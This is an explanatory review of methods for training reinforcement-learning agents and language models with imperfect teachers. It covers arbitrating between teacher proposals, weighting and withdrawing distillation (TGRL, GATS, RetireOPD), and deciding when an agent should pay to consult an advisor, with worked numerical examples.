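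At each step, every teacher and the agent's own policy each propose an action. A neural network called the critic estimates the total future reward from each proposal. To represent the critic's uncertainty, the program switches off a random part of the network before each evaluation. The estimates therefore vary between evaluations, and they vary more where the critic has learned less. The agent prefers the proposal with the highest estimate in one such draw, which is a form of Thompson sampling.

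The critic rates each action regardless of who proposed it. The agent therefore doesn't need to track how much to trust each teacher, and a teacher who is good in one state and useless in the next causes no special difficulty.

A commitment rule limits switching between sources. The agent estimates the probability that a new proposal is better than the current source's, and switches only if that probability reaches a threshold. The threshold falls with every step that the agent stays with the same source. If it starts at 90% and is multiplied by 0.95 at each step, the agent can switch to a proposal with a 70% chance of being better only after staying for five steps, when the threshold is just under 70%.

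The agent learns mostly from actions that others proposed, and the passive networks of Ostrovski and colleagues failed in this situation. Kurenkov and colleagues try to reduce the problem by training the critic as if the arbitration rule, rather than the agent's own policy, will choose the next action. In the earlier example, such a critic would give taking the valve apart a high rating if the technician is likely to finish the job. This rating is correct during training but misleading once the technician has left.

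The test results suggest that this did little harm. In one task, a simulated agent had to visit the four corners of a square in a given order, with one teacher per corner. After training, the agent did better alone than the mixture of sources had during training. It also came to rely on its own policy as training went on. A rival method, which trained a separate network to choose the source, ended up using only the teachers, and its agent did much worse without them.

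In the task of picking up and placing a cube, AC-Teach learned faster and reached a higher final performance than all the rival methods. When the only teacher was an imprecise one that could only help with picking up, none of the rivals learned the task, but AC-Teach came close to the level of an imprecise teacher for the whole task. Adding teachers that acted at random slowed AC-Teach down here, but not in the task with the corners. Surprisingly, imprecise and partial teachers led to better results than a single teacher that could do everything, perhaps because they gave the agent more varied experience.

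Commitment helped in the cube task and in another where the arm had to sweep a cube with a hook, but made no difference in the task with the corners. Kurenkov and colleagues suggest that commitment matters when a wrong move, such as pushing the cube away, is hard to undo. A designer should probably treat commitment as a setting to test for each task. All three tasks were simulations, with five runs per result.

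### What can be proved with several imperfect teachers

AC-Teach came without a guarantee. In *Policy Improvement via Imitation of Multiple Oracles*, Cheng, Kolobov and Agarwal (2020) asked what an agent should be able to achieve with several flawed teachers, which they call oracles. Matching the teacher with the best overall return is too modest a goal. In one of their examples, two teachers each earn 1/2, an agent that switches between them once earns 3/4, and one that switches twice earns the maximum of 1.

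Cheng and colleagues propose using the highest value (expected return from there on) that any teacher has in each state as the benchmark for that state. They prove that an agent that always follows the teacher with the highest value in its current state does at least as well as every teacher, from every state. Each teacher's value assumes that it will finish the task alone, so switching to a teacher with a higher value in the next state raises the expected total return. On average, the expected total return therefore never falls during the task.

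This agent may still gain nothing. Suppose a pump job has two stages, diagnosis and repair, and a wrong diagnosis always leads to failure. Technician A is better at diagnosis and technician B at repair.

| Rule | Correct diagnosis | Repair then works | Pumps fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follow A | 90% | 40% | 36% |
| Always follow B | 50% | 80% | 40% |
| Follow the technician with the higher value in each state | 50% | 80% | 40% |
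| Look one step ahead | 90% | 80% | 72% |

B has the higher value at the start (40% against 36%) and again after a correct diagnosis, so the agent in the third row never follows A. The agent in the last row estimates the best technician's chance of success after each possible action. A's method of diagnosis leads to a state worth 80% nine times in ten, for a value of 72%, while B's gives 40%. Cheng and colleagues prove that looking one step ahead also does at least as well as every teacher, and they base their algorithm on it. It can still do worse than following the highest-value teacher in each state, because it assumes that a single teacher will finish the task from the next state. In one of their examples, looking one step ahead earns 3/4 and following the highest-value teacher earns 1.

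In practice the agent doesn't know the teachers' values and has to estimate them. Their algorithm, MAMBA, lets the agent act until a random moment, when a randomly chosen teacher takes over and finishes the episode. The rewards after the handover show how well that teacher does from a state that the agent itself reached, as in DAgger. The agent never needs to see the teacher's actions, but the teacher must be able to take control. MAMBA then runs the agent alone for a full episode and adjusts its policy towards actions that improve on the benchmark. After N rounds, the expected return of the best policy so far is at least

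V + Δ − ε − C × (bias + √(variance / N)).

V is the benchmark averaged over starting states, Δ is the gain from looking ahead (never negative), ε is the loss if the agent's network can't represent the lookahead policy, and C is a constant. The last term comes from errors in the estimates that guide learning. More rounds reduce the effect of noise but not of bias, so if the agent persistently misjudges its teachers' values, it is no longer guaranteed to match the teachers.

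A setting called λ determines how far ahead the agent looks before it relies on the teachers' values. At 0 the agent looks one step ahead, at 0.9 about ten steps on average, and at 1 it does ordinary reinforcement learning. Looking further ahead makes the agent less dependent on its teachers but makes its learning noisier. In a simulated pole-balancing task with one mediocre teacher, an agent with λ at 0 learned faster than one without a teacher and clearly beat the teacher, but did not reach the best possible score. An agent with λ at 0.9 scored higher, and one with λ at 0.5 did worst of all.

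On three harder tasks, Cheng and colleagues gave MAMBA up to eight partially trained policies as teachers. Adding teachers that were worse overall than the first one improved learning, since even a weaker teacher can be the best in some states. The benefit was smaller in the tasks with more complicated bodies to control. Each additional teacher needs its own value estimates, so with a fixed number of episodes every estimate becomes less accurate. The teachers also have to show some meaningful behaviour, because completely random ones offer nothing to improve on.

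Later algorithms address these two limits. *Blending Imitation and Reinforcement Learning for Robust Policy Improvement* (2023) describes one called MAPS, which actively selects which teacher to learn from and did better than MAMBA in experiments. The paper's own algorithm, RPI, adds the agent's policy to the set of teachers, so the agent can improve on itself even when all the other teachers are poor. In the pump example, an agent whose repairs worked 90% of the time after a correct diagnosis would then measure itself against its own 90% in that state instead of technician B's 80%.

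## Weighting imitation against reward, and withdrawing the teacher

The rules for longer tasks decide who acts at each step. A designer can also leave all the acting to the student and decide how strongly the teacher should shape what it learns. The arbitration rule is then a weight in the student's training goal:

reward + weight × agreement with the teacher.

One measure of agreement is the logarithm of the probability the teacher would have given the student's action. It is 0 if the teacher was certain to take that action and negative otherwise.

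Even a small weight on imitation can change what the student learns. Suppose a technician cleans the filter nine times in ten and otherwise replaces the valve. Cleaning fixes 70% of faults and replacing fixes 80%. Always cleaning scores 0.7 + weight × ln 0.9, and always replacing scores 0.8 + weight × ln 0.1. If the weight stays above about 0.05, the student will prefer cleaning however long it trains. But a student that has never succeeded can't learn from reward alone, so it needs the teacher at first. The designer has to decide how large to make the weight, whether to vary it between situations, and when to reduce it to zero.

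### The imitation gap

*TGRL* (Shenfeld, Hong and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with a small maze called Tiger Door. A corridor splits into two branches. One leads to a goal with a positive reward and the other to a trap with a negative one, and the two swap places at random between episodes. The teacher sees which is which and walks straight to the goal. The student can't see them unless it first touches a pink button.

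A student trained only to copy follows the teacher to the fork, where the teacher goes left in half of the episodes and right in the other half. Both cases look the same to the student, so it learns to take each branch with equal probability and reaches the goal 50% of the time. Touching the button first would raise this to 100%, but the student can't learn to do this by copying, because the teacher never needs the button. More demonstrations wouldn't help, because the student has already learned the teacher's average behaviour correctly.

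Weihs, Jain and colleagues, in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, prove that this averaging is general. In any situation, a perfect copier learns the average of what the teacher does in all the states that look the same to the copier. (They use "imitation gap" for the resulting difference between the two policies, whereas here it means the reward lost because of it.)

Their Poisoned Doors example shows that copying can also hinder later learning. The first of four doors gives a reward of 1 but needs a fixed code, which the student doesn't know. The other three give rewards of 2, −2 and −2, shuffled every episode. The teacher knows which door gives 2 and always opens it. A student that copies the teacher doesn't know, so it picks one of those three doors at random and averages −0.67, although entering the code every time would give it 1. If the designer then switches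 to training on reward, the student has to unlearn its habit of ignoring the first door and find the code by chance. If the code has four digits, only one combination in 10,000 is correct.

The size of the gap matters in practice. In another task, Weihs and colleagues varied how far the teacher and the student could see. Students learned better policies from teachers whose range of vision was closest to their own.

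### Two earlier ways to set the weight

ADVISOR, the method that Weihs and colleagues proposed in 2021, gives each situation its own weight. It trains a second policy that only copies the teacher, using what the student can observe. Where this copy reproduces the teacher's action with confidence, the student can imitate the teacher too, so imitation gets most of the weight. Elsewhere the student learns mainly from reward. The weight on imitation is

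w = e^(−α × d),

and reward gets 1 − w. Here d measures how far the copy's action probabilities are from the teacher's (their Kullback–Leibler divergence), and α sets how sharply the weight falls. If the teacher always names one action, w is the copy's probability for that action raised to the power α. With α at 4, a copy that gives the teacher's action 98% yields a weight of 0.92, and one that gives it 50% yields 0.06.

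In Poisoned Doors, ADVISOR earned the full reward of 1. The best method that used only reward earned 0, and the best earlier combination of imitation and reward lost 0.17. In a search for objects in simulated homes, ADVISOR's main benefit was faster early learning. After a tenth of the training, it succeeded in 22.7% of attempts, compared with 11.1% for reward alone, but by the end reward alone was slightly ahead, at 31.6% to ADVISOR's 29.9%.

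This approach has a weakness in Tiger Door. The student can copy the teacher perfectly along the whole corridor, so the weight on imitation stays high there and drops only at the fork, after the student has passed the point where it should have turned aside to the button. When Shenfeld and colleagues tested their own version of ADVISOR on the maze, it did about as well as pure copying.

Their own method, TGRL, asks whether the teacher is helping at all. It trains two policies side by side, one on reward plus agreement with the teacher and the other on reward alone. If the taught policy earns more reward, the weight on the teacher rises. If the other earns more, the weight falls. The weight is

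α / (1 + λ),

where α is the largest weight allowed and λ is a multiplier that can't go below zero. After each comparison, the new λ is

old λ − step size × (reward of the taught policy − reward of the other).

Suppose α, λ and the step size are all 1, so the weight is 1/2. If the taught policy is ahead by 0.2, λ falls to 0.8 and the weight rises to 1/1.8, or about 0.56. If it is behind by 0.2 instead, λ rises to 1.2 and the weight falls to about 0.45.

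Each policy collects half of the episodes and both learn from all of them, so the reward-only learner doesn't lack practice. In Tiger Door, students trained with TGRL always reached the goal, even when their teacher reached it in only 40% of episodes. In a harder task, a simulated robot hand had to turn a pen to a target angle using only touch, while its teacher had access to the pen's position.

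| Policy | Success at turning the pen |
|---|---|
| Teacher, which sees the pen | 78% |
| Student trained on reward alone | 47% |
| Student trained to copy | 54% |
| Student trained with TGRL | 73% |

The weight started high and fell during training, and TGRL did better than any of the fixed weights tested.

The comparison is informative only if the reward-only policy learns something. If it never finds a reward, a taught policy that earns any reward stays ahead, and the weight rises towards its maximum even if the teacher is mediocre. Shenfeld and colleagues also warn that a student may get stuck near the teacher's policy if it would have to get worse before getting better.

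### When every attempt fails

Language models often start out in this position. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common way to train them on reward, the model makes several attempts at the same task. Each attempt's score is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. If all the attempts fail or all succeed, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

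If each attempt succeeds with probability p, a group of G attempts contains both successes and failures with probability

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G,

as Qiao, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Imitation to Reward Discovery*, point out. For groups of eight, this is 99% at a success rate of one half, 57% at one in ten and only 8% at one in a hundred. A weak student therefore wastes most of its attempts.

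One remedy is to give the student complete solutions from a teacher (teacher traces), either before reward training or as extra members of a group. Another is to give it the first part of a solution and let it finish, as with the logic puzzles described earlier. *Think Outside the Policy* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) instead shows the student a worked example of a different problem before one additional attempt, so it needs no stronger model. If that attempt reaches the right answer, it replaces one of the eight ordinary attempts. When the other seven have failed, its score is about +2.6 and theirs are about −0.4, so the student can learn from the group. A variant adds a bonus for successful guided attempts that shrinks steadily to zero over the training run. The method raised average accuracy on mathematics tests by up to 4.1 percentage points over GRPO.

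A teacher's solution mostly visits situations that a competent model would reach. On-policy distillation works on the student's own attempts instead. The student writes the whole attempt, and the teacher scores each token by

ln(teacher's probability ÷ student's probability).

If the student gave a token 20% and the teacher gives it 60%, the score is ln 3 = +1.1, and training makes the token more likely. If the student gave it 50% and the teacher gives it 5%, the score is −2.3, and training makes it less likely. Like DAgger, on-policy distillation teaches the student in the situations its own mistakes create. It also works when every attempt fails. Using groups of failed attempts, Qiao and colleagues measured how much a single training update raised the logarithm of the student's probability for the teacher's choices where the two had disagreed. The increase was 0.183 with on-policy distillation,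 0.128 with training on the teacher's solutions and 0.004 with GRPO.

### GATS: less guidance as the student catches up

In *Guide, Then Let Go*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured when this guidance stops helping. They used eight versions of a 3-billion-parameter student, each more capable than the last, and a frozen 1.5-billion-parameter teacher that had already trained on the same household tasks. They trained each version for 15 more updates, once on reward alone and once on reward plus distillation. The table gives five of the eight comparisons, in percentage points.

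| Teacher's lead over the student | Effect of adding distillation |
|---|---|
| 41.3 | +14.1 |
| 19.0 | +5.2 |
| 9.6 | +2.2 |
| −0.8 | −3.0 |
| −9.9 | −20.8 |

The teacher helped less as the student caught up and began to do harm at about the point where the two were equal. The harm then grew quickly, and a teacher 10 points behind the student hurt it more than a teacher 41 points ahead had helped it. These are short runs with one pair of models on one set of tasks, and the researchers don't present parity as the best point to withdraw the teacher in general.

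Their method, gap-adaptive teacher scheduling (GATS), ties the weight on distillation to this gap:

weight = 1 − (student's recent success rate ÷ teacher's success rate),

with a minimum of zero. The student's rate is its average over the last five updates, and the teacher's is a fixed reference from the end of its own training. For a 3-billion-parameter teacher on the household tasks, the reference was 0.74.

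| Student's recent success rate | Weight on the teacher |
|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.80 |
| 0.50 | 0.32 |
| 0.74 | 0, and the teacher leaves for good |

The weight starts at 1 because there is nothing to average before the first update. Once the student reaches the reference, training continues on reward alone, even if the student's success rate later drops.

Huang, Xu and colleagues tested GATS on household tasks described in text (ALFWorld), online shopping (WebShop) and simulated science experiments (ScienceWorld). The next table gives average success over five test sets, two of which contain unfamiliar tasks. Model sizes are in billions of parameters.

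| Training | 1.5B teacher, 7B student | 1.5B teacher, 14B student | 3B teacher, 7B student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 53.0% | 61.9% | 53.0% |
| Reward plus teacher at a fixed weight of 1 | 39.1% | 40.9% | 51.2% |
| Reward plus teacher on a preset schedule (ATOD) | 49.7% | 47.7% | 61.2% |
| GATS | 64.8% | 66.3% | 64.7% |
| The teacher itself | 40.9% | 40.9% | 50.8% |

With a fixed weight, every student finished within two points of its teacher, even the 14-billion-parameter student that would have reached 61.9% without a teacher. With GATS, a teacher about a fifth of the student's size gave the student a better start and did not limit it later. The small teacher also needs little computing time. In the runs with the 3-billion-parameter teacher, GATS was 13 to 18 points ahead of reward alone in training success after the same computing time, including the time spent training the teacher.

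The evidence that the weight has to follow the gap is weaker. Huang, Xu and colleagues also tried reducing the weight linearly to zero over a preset number of updates. On the three main test sets, a decline over 20 updates averaged 68.3%, close to the 69.7% for GATS. Declines over 40, 60 and 80 updates averaged 59.6%, 63.3% and 63.5%. It would be odd for 40 updates to be worse than both 20 and 60, so some of these differences are probably chance. Each figure comes from three evaluations of a single trained student, so it doesn't capture variation between training runs. A 12-point lead over reward alone is unlikely to be chance, but much of a 4-point lead, like that of the 14-billion-parameter student, could be. The practical advantage of GATS is that the designer doesn't have to search for the right number of updates.

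### Other ways to decide when the teacher should leave

Qiao and colleagues use the teacher only for a warm-up. Their 4-billion-parameter student trained for 40 steps on distillation from a 32-billion-parameter teacher, then for 60 steps on reward. It succeeded 96.7% of the time on unfamiliar household tasks, compared with 86.6% after 100 steps of reward alone and 53.5% after 100 steps of distillation alone. When the warm-up instead used the teacher's own successful solutions, the success rate was 87.8%.

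A student can learn quickly from reward even if it still fails often when the teacher is withdrawn. On familiar household tasks, students succeeded 46.8% of the time after a distillation warm-up and 56.0% after a warm-up on reward. Over the next 20 steps of reward training, the distilled students gained 41.8 points, while the others gained only 11.4. This is probably partly because distillation had taught the students to recover from their mistakes. Repeated invalid commands made up 3.2% of their actions, compared with 10.1% after training on the teacher's solutions. When the researchers removed the teacher's scores for only these commands, the early gain fell to 34.6 points. When they removed a similar number of scores at random, it was 42.0.

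Using a fixed warm-up requires choosing its length. With a smaller student, a longer warm-up made success on the household tasks more consistent. On the science tasks, 20 extra steps raised the average score but lowered the share of tasks that the student completed in all eight attempts. Qiao and colleagues advise choosing the length by testing the student after its reward training, which requires several complete runs.

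Other methods use a signal measured during training to decide when to withdraw the teacher. *RELAY* (2026) withdraws it when the student has stopped getting closer to it. The method averages the distillation loss over consecutive windows and compares the averages. If the average falls from 0.50 to 0.40, the student is still learning from the teacher, whereas a fall from 0.50 to 0.499 suggests that it has little left to learn. The teacher is withdrawn after several such small falls in a row.

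*RetireOPD* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) also requires the student to reach 90% of the teacher's success rate before the guidance ends, so that a temporary stall doesn't end it too soon. The teacher and student start as the same model, but the teacher trains on reward with written task advice that the student never sees. The right time to stop the guidance ranged from step 50 to step 90, depending on the model and task. On the household tasks, a 3-billion-parameter student finished at 93.8%, compared with 79.7% for its teacher and 75.0% for training on reward alone.

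Yu and colleagues also found that a fixed weight could help. Their 1.5-billion-parameter student scored 87.5% on the household tasks with the teacher present throughout, compared with 72.8% for reward alone. Withdrawing the teacher raised the score only from 87.5% to 89.8%. Their fixed weight was 0.01, whereas the one that did so much harm in the GATS experiments was 1. The two teams used different teachers and students, so the size of the weight may not explain the whole difference. Even so, the GATS result is evidence against giving imitation of a weak teacher a large weight throughout training, but not against every permanent teacher.

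Guidance can also fade by covering less of the student's work. *GIFT* (2026) keeps the weight at 1 but applies it to fewer and fewer tokens until none are left. For robots, *Vision-Language-Action Jump-Starting for Reinforcement Learning Robotic Agents* (Moroncelli, Zanetti and colleagues, 2026) reduces both how often the teacher is queried and how much of its advice counts. The teacher is a large model that turns camera images and instructions into movements, but it is too slow and imprecise to control the arm itself. The program queries it for a few movements per round of practice and spreads each over several control steps. The student's penalty for moving in a different direction from the teacher is 1 − cos(angle), so a movement 60 degrees off has a penalty of 0.5, while one in the right direction at half the speed has none. As the student's rewards improve, the program queries the teacher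 less often, and it stops for good when a measure of improvement passes 3. This cut the practice needed by more than half on several of six simulated tasks. The researchers chose the value 3 by looking at runs on those same tasks, so another robot would probably need a different one.

### Keeping the teacher but changing what it teaches

A teacher's preferred action can be a bad choice for a particular student, even when the teacher is far more skilled. In the earlier example, taking the valve apart succeeded 90% of the time if the technician finished the job but only 20% if the agent did. Cleaning the filter succeeded 60% of the time. If training raises the agent's probability of taking the valve apart from 30% to 50%, the agent agrees more with the technician, but its success rate falls from 48% to 40%. In *Reward-Aligned Reweighting for On-Policy Distillation*, Xu, Su and colleagues (2026)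 prove more generally that a small move towards the teacher lowers the student's expected reward whenever the teacher tends to prefer actions that the student is worse at following up.

The method therefore gives a correction more weight when it fits the result. After a successful attempt, it strengthens the teacher's positive corrections and weakens the negative ones, and after a failure it does the reverse. The total amount of correction in each attempt stays the same. Across seven mathematics tests, the method improved on ordinary distillation by an average of 3.5 points for a student with 1.7 billion parameters and 2.4 points for one with 4 billion.

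At the setting they used, the adjustment is very small. Each correction is multiplied by a number between 0 and 1, and a rescaling then restores the total. For a disagreement of median size, the multiplier is 0.50025 if the correction fits the result and 0.49975 if it doesn't. The multipliers reach 0.73 and 0.27 only when a disagreement is about 1,000 times the median, so the method acts mainly on the few tokens where teacher and student differ enormously. Keeping the adjustment small elsewhere is reasonable, because a single result gives little information about any one token in a long solution.

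*Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distilled Reward Shaping* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to whole groups of attempts. Its reliability gate compares the average reward of attempts in which the teacher was confident about the student's words with that of attempts in which it wasn't. Suppose the averages are 0.6 and 0.4, and the program multiplies the difference by 5 before converting it to a number between 0 and 1. The gate is then 0.73, and the teacher's scores count for more. With the averages reversed it is 0.27, and with equal averages it is 0.50. When every attempt in a group fails, the averages are always equal, so the gate is 0.50 whether or not the teacher is reliable, even though the student depends on the teacher most in these cases.

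*Residual Advantage* limits the teacher's role instead of testing its reliability. The result alone determines a solution's average score, and the teacher only moves credit between its tokens. Suppose a correct solution has a score of +1, and the teacher's comparison gives two tokens values of 0.03 and −0.01. The program subtracts their average from each value, multiplies by the method's weight of 10 and adds the solution's score, so the tokens score 1.2 and 0.8. If the solution's score had been zero, they would have scored +0.2 and −0.2, so the student can still learn when every solution in a group fails. The teacher's influence also has an upper limit that shrinks as the student's and teacher's probabilities converge, so guidance fades without a schedule. The method outperformed reward training alone in all 24 comparisons and raised average accuracy by 1.7 to 3.6 points.

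A variant called Co-RA also trains the teacher. After each batch, a small add-on to the teacher learns from the rewards of the student's attempts, so that the teacher's later advice suits the student better. This raised average accuracy by another 1.0 to 1.5 points, but the chance of solving a problem at least once in eight tries rose in some cases and fell in others.

### Withdraw the teacher or reshape it?

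Some methods gain by removing the teacher and others by keeping it, perhaps because only some of the students overtook their teachers. The students in GATS and RetireOPD did. In the experiments with *Residual Advantage*, the best student averaged 38.6% and its teacher 44.0%, so the student never reached the point where GATS found that the teacher's help became harmful. If a student surpassed its teacher by solving problems differently, the distance between the two models would grow, and guidance that fades as they converge might not fade. Nobody has yet compared the two kinds of method using a student that overtakes its teacher.

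The rules for withdrawal also give different results when the teacher sees more than the student. The technician who can hear which kind of fault the pump has fixes 90%, while a student that can't hear the difference can fix at most 80%. Under the GATS formula, the weight never falls below 1 − 0.8/0.9 = 0.11, so the teacher keeps pulling the student towards a mixture of the two repairs. RetireOPD would withdraw the teacher only at a success rate of 81%, which the student can't reach. The rule in *RELAY* would withdraw the teacher because the student's agreement with it would soon stop improving. But that rule could also withdraw a teacher during a temporary stall, which is why Yu and colleagues added their second condition. TGRL's comparison with an untaught student deals with both cases, but it requires training a second policy.

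The hidden information in the RetireOPD experiments was general advice about household tasks, which a student can learn and then no longer need to read. In Tiger Door, the student has to find out something new in every episode, so it can't learn the hidden information in advance. The success of the RetireOPD students is therefore little evidence of how a student would do in Tiger Door.

All the language-model students in these studies had 14 billion parameters or fewer. The withdrawal results for GATS, RetireOPD and the warm-up method come from text-based simulations, including ALFWorld in all three cases. The evidence for reshaping comes mostly from mathematics, where a program can check the answer. A larger model that already succeeds in a fair share of its attempts would have fewer groups of attempts that all fail, so a teacher might help it less. Where no program can check the result,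 GATS would have no reliable success rate for its formula.

None of these experiments set out to test a teacher that gets worse as training goes on. Most of the teachers did not change during training. Co-RA's teacher learned from the rewards of the student's attempts, and Zhang and colleagues used the student itself, given written advice, as the teacher, so that teacher changed as the student learned. Withdrawing the teacher permanently is safe if the tasks stay the same and the student keeps improving. If the tasks change, the student may again do worse than its old teacher would, but can no longer consult it. Huang, Xu and colleagues list bringing the teacher back when tasks change as future work.

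## When a question is worth its cost

A teacher that stays available after training usually charges for its answers. The value of a consultation is

expected result with the advice − expected result without it − price,

with all three in the same units. Suppose that asking the technician costs as much as 0.05 of a successful repair, and that the agent meets two kinds of fault.

| Fault | Agent's confidence in its first choice | Success alone | Success with advice | Value of asking |
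|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rattle | 90% | 50% | 80% | +0.25 |
| Leak | 50% | 90% | 92% | −0.03 |

The agent is overconfident about rattles. With leaks, it doesn't know which repair to try first, but it can see immediately whether a repair has worked and try another. An agent that asks for advice whenever its confidence is below 70% would ask about the leak, where it hardly needs help, and not about the rattle.

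If the agent learns from the answer, the answer's value also includes better handling of later faults. An answer that teaches it to handle rattles as well as the technician, with 20 more rattles to come, is worth 21 × 0.30 − 0.05 = 6.25 repairs. A learning agent should therefore ask many of its questions early. An agent that doesn't learn should ask only when it expects the answer to help with the current task by more than it loses by asking.

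### Spending a fixed allowance

Early research set a limit on the number of answers instead of a price. Torrey and Taylor (2013), in *Teaching on a Budget*, let a trained teacher advise a new student on 1,000 moves of the arcade game Pac-Man. That is about half the moves in one well-played game, and the students trained for 1,000 games. They compared four ways of spending the allowance:

- Early advising gives advice on every move until the allowance runs out.
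- Importance advising gives it only where the choice matters, which means that the teacher's value for the best action exceeds its value for the worst by a set threshold.
- Mistake correcting also requires the student to announce its move, and the teacher speaks up only if the move is wrong.
- Predictive advising replaces the announcement with the teacher's guess, based on the student's past moves.

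Mistake correcting consistently beat importance advising. Early advising greatly helped students with a simple description of the game, but made no significant difference to students with a richer one. The best schedules for the richer description spread the same 1,000 pieces of advice over 20 to 100 games. Predictive advising did well when the teacher guessed about 80% of moves correctly, but fell slightly behind importance advising when it guessed only 61%. Torrey and Taylor tried ten thresholds for each teacher and reported the best, which probably overstates the performance of every method except early advising, which has no threshold to tune.

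Importance is only a rough guide to the value of advice. Suppose the three repairs work on 80%, 80% and 20% of one kind of fault, and on 80%, 20% and 20% of another. The gap between best and worst is 60 points in both cases, but a student that chooses at random loses an average of 20 points on the first and 40 on the second. *Reinforcement Learning Agents Providing Advice in Complex Video Games* (Taylor, Carboni and colleagues, 2014) proposed using the variance of the values, or their average distance from the mean, because the gap depends only on the extremes. Both of those measures are also the same for these two faults. None of the three depends on what the student was about to do, which is probably why mistake correcting has an advantage. *Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents* points out that the teacher's values can also be too high for a student that won't follow through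 as the teacher would.

In all these schemes the teacher has to watch every move, which takes attention even when it gives no advice. *Interactive Teaching Strategies for Agent Training* takes this into account and proposes that student and teacher decide jointly when to start a consultation. In *Student-Initiated Action Advising via Advice Novelty*, the student decides alone and is more likely to ask in unfamiliar states. It measures unfamiliarity by training a small neural network to reproduce the output of a fixed random network. The error is large in states unlike those the small network has trained on. The student asks with a probability equal to this error divided by a threshold, capped at 1.

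The network trains only on states where the student received advice, so a state stays "new" until the teacher has given advice in a similar one. This matters if the teacher arrives late. By then, a student that asks only when it is uncertain might have settled on a mediocre policy and have too little uncertainty left to ask for advice.

On Asterix, a small arcade game, students allowed 50,000 requests over 1.5 million steps finished with an average score of 24.3 under this rule. Students that asked at every step until they ran out of requests scored 23.7, and students without a teacher scored 11.3, so early advice accounted for nearly all the benefit. But in a simpler maze, students that could ask on half of their 100,000 steps and used all their requests at the start did badly because they had too little practice with their own policies.

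### Asking only for what the agent can't learn alone

A lock with 20 switches has about a million settings, and only one opens it. A teacher can show the right one in a single demonstration. But if the lock's handle sometimes sticks, the agent can find out how often by trying it. In *Blending Autonomous Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning*, Walsh, Hewlett and Morrison (2011) designed a scheme in which the agent learns the switch setting from the teacher and the handle's reliability from its own attempts.

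Before each attempt, the student tells the teacher how much reward it expects. The teacher gives a demonstration only if this forecast is well below what the teacher itself earns. The student bases its forecast on an incomplete model of the task. If it could fill a gap by exploring for a reasonable number of steps, it assumes the best outcome, which leads it to explore. If exploring could take exponentially long, it may assume failure. A low forecast therefore suggests that the student is missing something it can't efficiently learn by itself.

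Suppose the teacher averages 0.9 and the margin is 0.1. A student that forecasts 0.3 gets a demonstration, but one that forecasts 0.95 and then earns 0.4 does not, because its own failures will correct its model. Leaving an overconfident student alone makes sense only if its failures do little harm, and Walsh and colleagues assume that demonstrations are far more burdensome than the student's own steps.

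In a block-stacking task, the student had to learn the conditions each action required and how often it succeeded when they were met. It usually needed one demonstration to learn the conditions and worked out the success rates alone. A student that always assumed the worst kept receiving demonstrations for several more episodes, while one that always assumed the best never received any and explored for a very long time. In another task, the teacher was an expert at hunting a monster but ignored the berries growing nearby. The student learned to hunt from the teacher and to pick berries from its own experience, so its policy ended up better than the teacher's.

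### What limited advice costs in theory

EXP4 needs a recommendation from every source on every fault. Kale (2013), in *Multiarmed Bandits With Limited Expert Advice*, analysed an agent that can hear only M of its N experts each time. The method divides the experts into groups of M and keeps a weight for each expert. On each fault it picks one group, with a probability equal to the group's share of the weight, and consults nobody else. It then draws an action from that group's advice and uses importance weighting to score the group's experts. With K actions and T rounds, its regret against the best expert is at most

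√(2 × min(K, M) × N × ln N × T / M).

For 30 technicians, 3 repairs and 20,000 faults, the formula gives the following limits.

| Technicians heard per fault | Limit on regret | Total consultations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,020 | 20,000 |
| 3 | 2,020 | 60,000 |
| 10 | 1,110 | 200,000 |
| 30 | 640 | 600,000 |

Hearing three technicians instead of one doesn't improve the guarantee, because they may recommend three different repairs and the agent can try only one. Kale proves that no other method could have a much better guarantee. Hearing all 30 lowers the limit on losses by 1,380 repairs but takes 580,000 more consultations. If actual losses matched the limits, the extra consultations would be worthwhile only when each one counted as less than about 0.0024 of a repair.

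Kale's agent asks equally often on every fault. In *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral*, DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues (2025) instead ask more often when the answer would settle more. They study deferral, in which a trained rule passes each case to one of several experts. Training such a rule normally requires every expert's answer to every training example. For each example, their method picks one expert at random and queries it with a probability equal to the largest difference between the losses that any two remaining candidate rules assign to that expert. If the largest difference is 0.5, it asks half the time, and if all the candidates agree, it doesn't ask. The resulting rules were as accurate as those from standard training, with less than 40% of the queries. The method reduces queries only during training, where the right answers are already known, and doesn't reduce how often the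 finished rule calls on an expert.

Finding out whether an answer was any good can also be expensive. Wei, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning with LLM Experts from Limited Feedback*, consider an agent that sends each of T prompts to one of K language models, but can afford to have only m of the responses graded. If d numbers describe each prompt, its regret is at most of order

d × T × √(K/m),

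apart from logarithms, so halving the regret takes four times as many grades. When a grade is due, the agent looks back over past prompts and picks the one that would teach it most. After 20 questions about billing and one about law, it would probably have the answer about law graded. An agent that could grade only the latest response might learn nothing useful, because the prompts that happened to arrive at grading time could be unlike all the others.

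### ARIA: learning from final results when to ask

None of these methods assigns a cost to a question asked in the middle of a long task. *Ask Your Advisor* (Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues, 2026) does this with a system called ARIA. A cheap language model, the executor, does all the work. A stronger and more expensive one, the advisor, can read everything done so far and recommend next steps, but it can't act. In the experiments, the executor was Google's Gemini 3 Flash and the advisor was Gemini 3.1 Pro. A small separate controller decides whether to consult the advisor. It makes this decision before each new instruction to the executor, when progress stalls and just before the executor delivers its result. It can consult the advisor at most four times per task.

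The controller ignores how confident the executor is. It looks at three things:

- how far the work has got (the first decision point, the next two, any later one, or delivery);
- whether the latest output contained an error, contained none, or doesn't exist yet;
- whether the executor has already had advice on this task.

This makes 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 states. For each state, the controller keeps one average for consulting and one for staying silent. It averages the final result of the task (1 for success, 0 for failure) minus a penalty for each consultation from that point on. On software tasks the penalty was 0.029. If consulting in some state led to 12 successes in 20 visits and silence to 9 in 20, with no other consultations afterwards, the averages would be 0.57 and 0.45, and the controller would consult. During training it made some of its choices at random, 40% at first and 10% later,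 so that it saw results for both options. The table stayed fixed after training.

With a penalty of 0.029, advice is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of success by about 3 percentage points. An average consultation cost about $0.049, so setting the penalty at this level amounts to valuing a solved task at $1.66.

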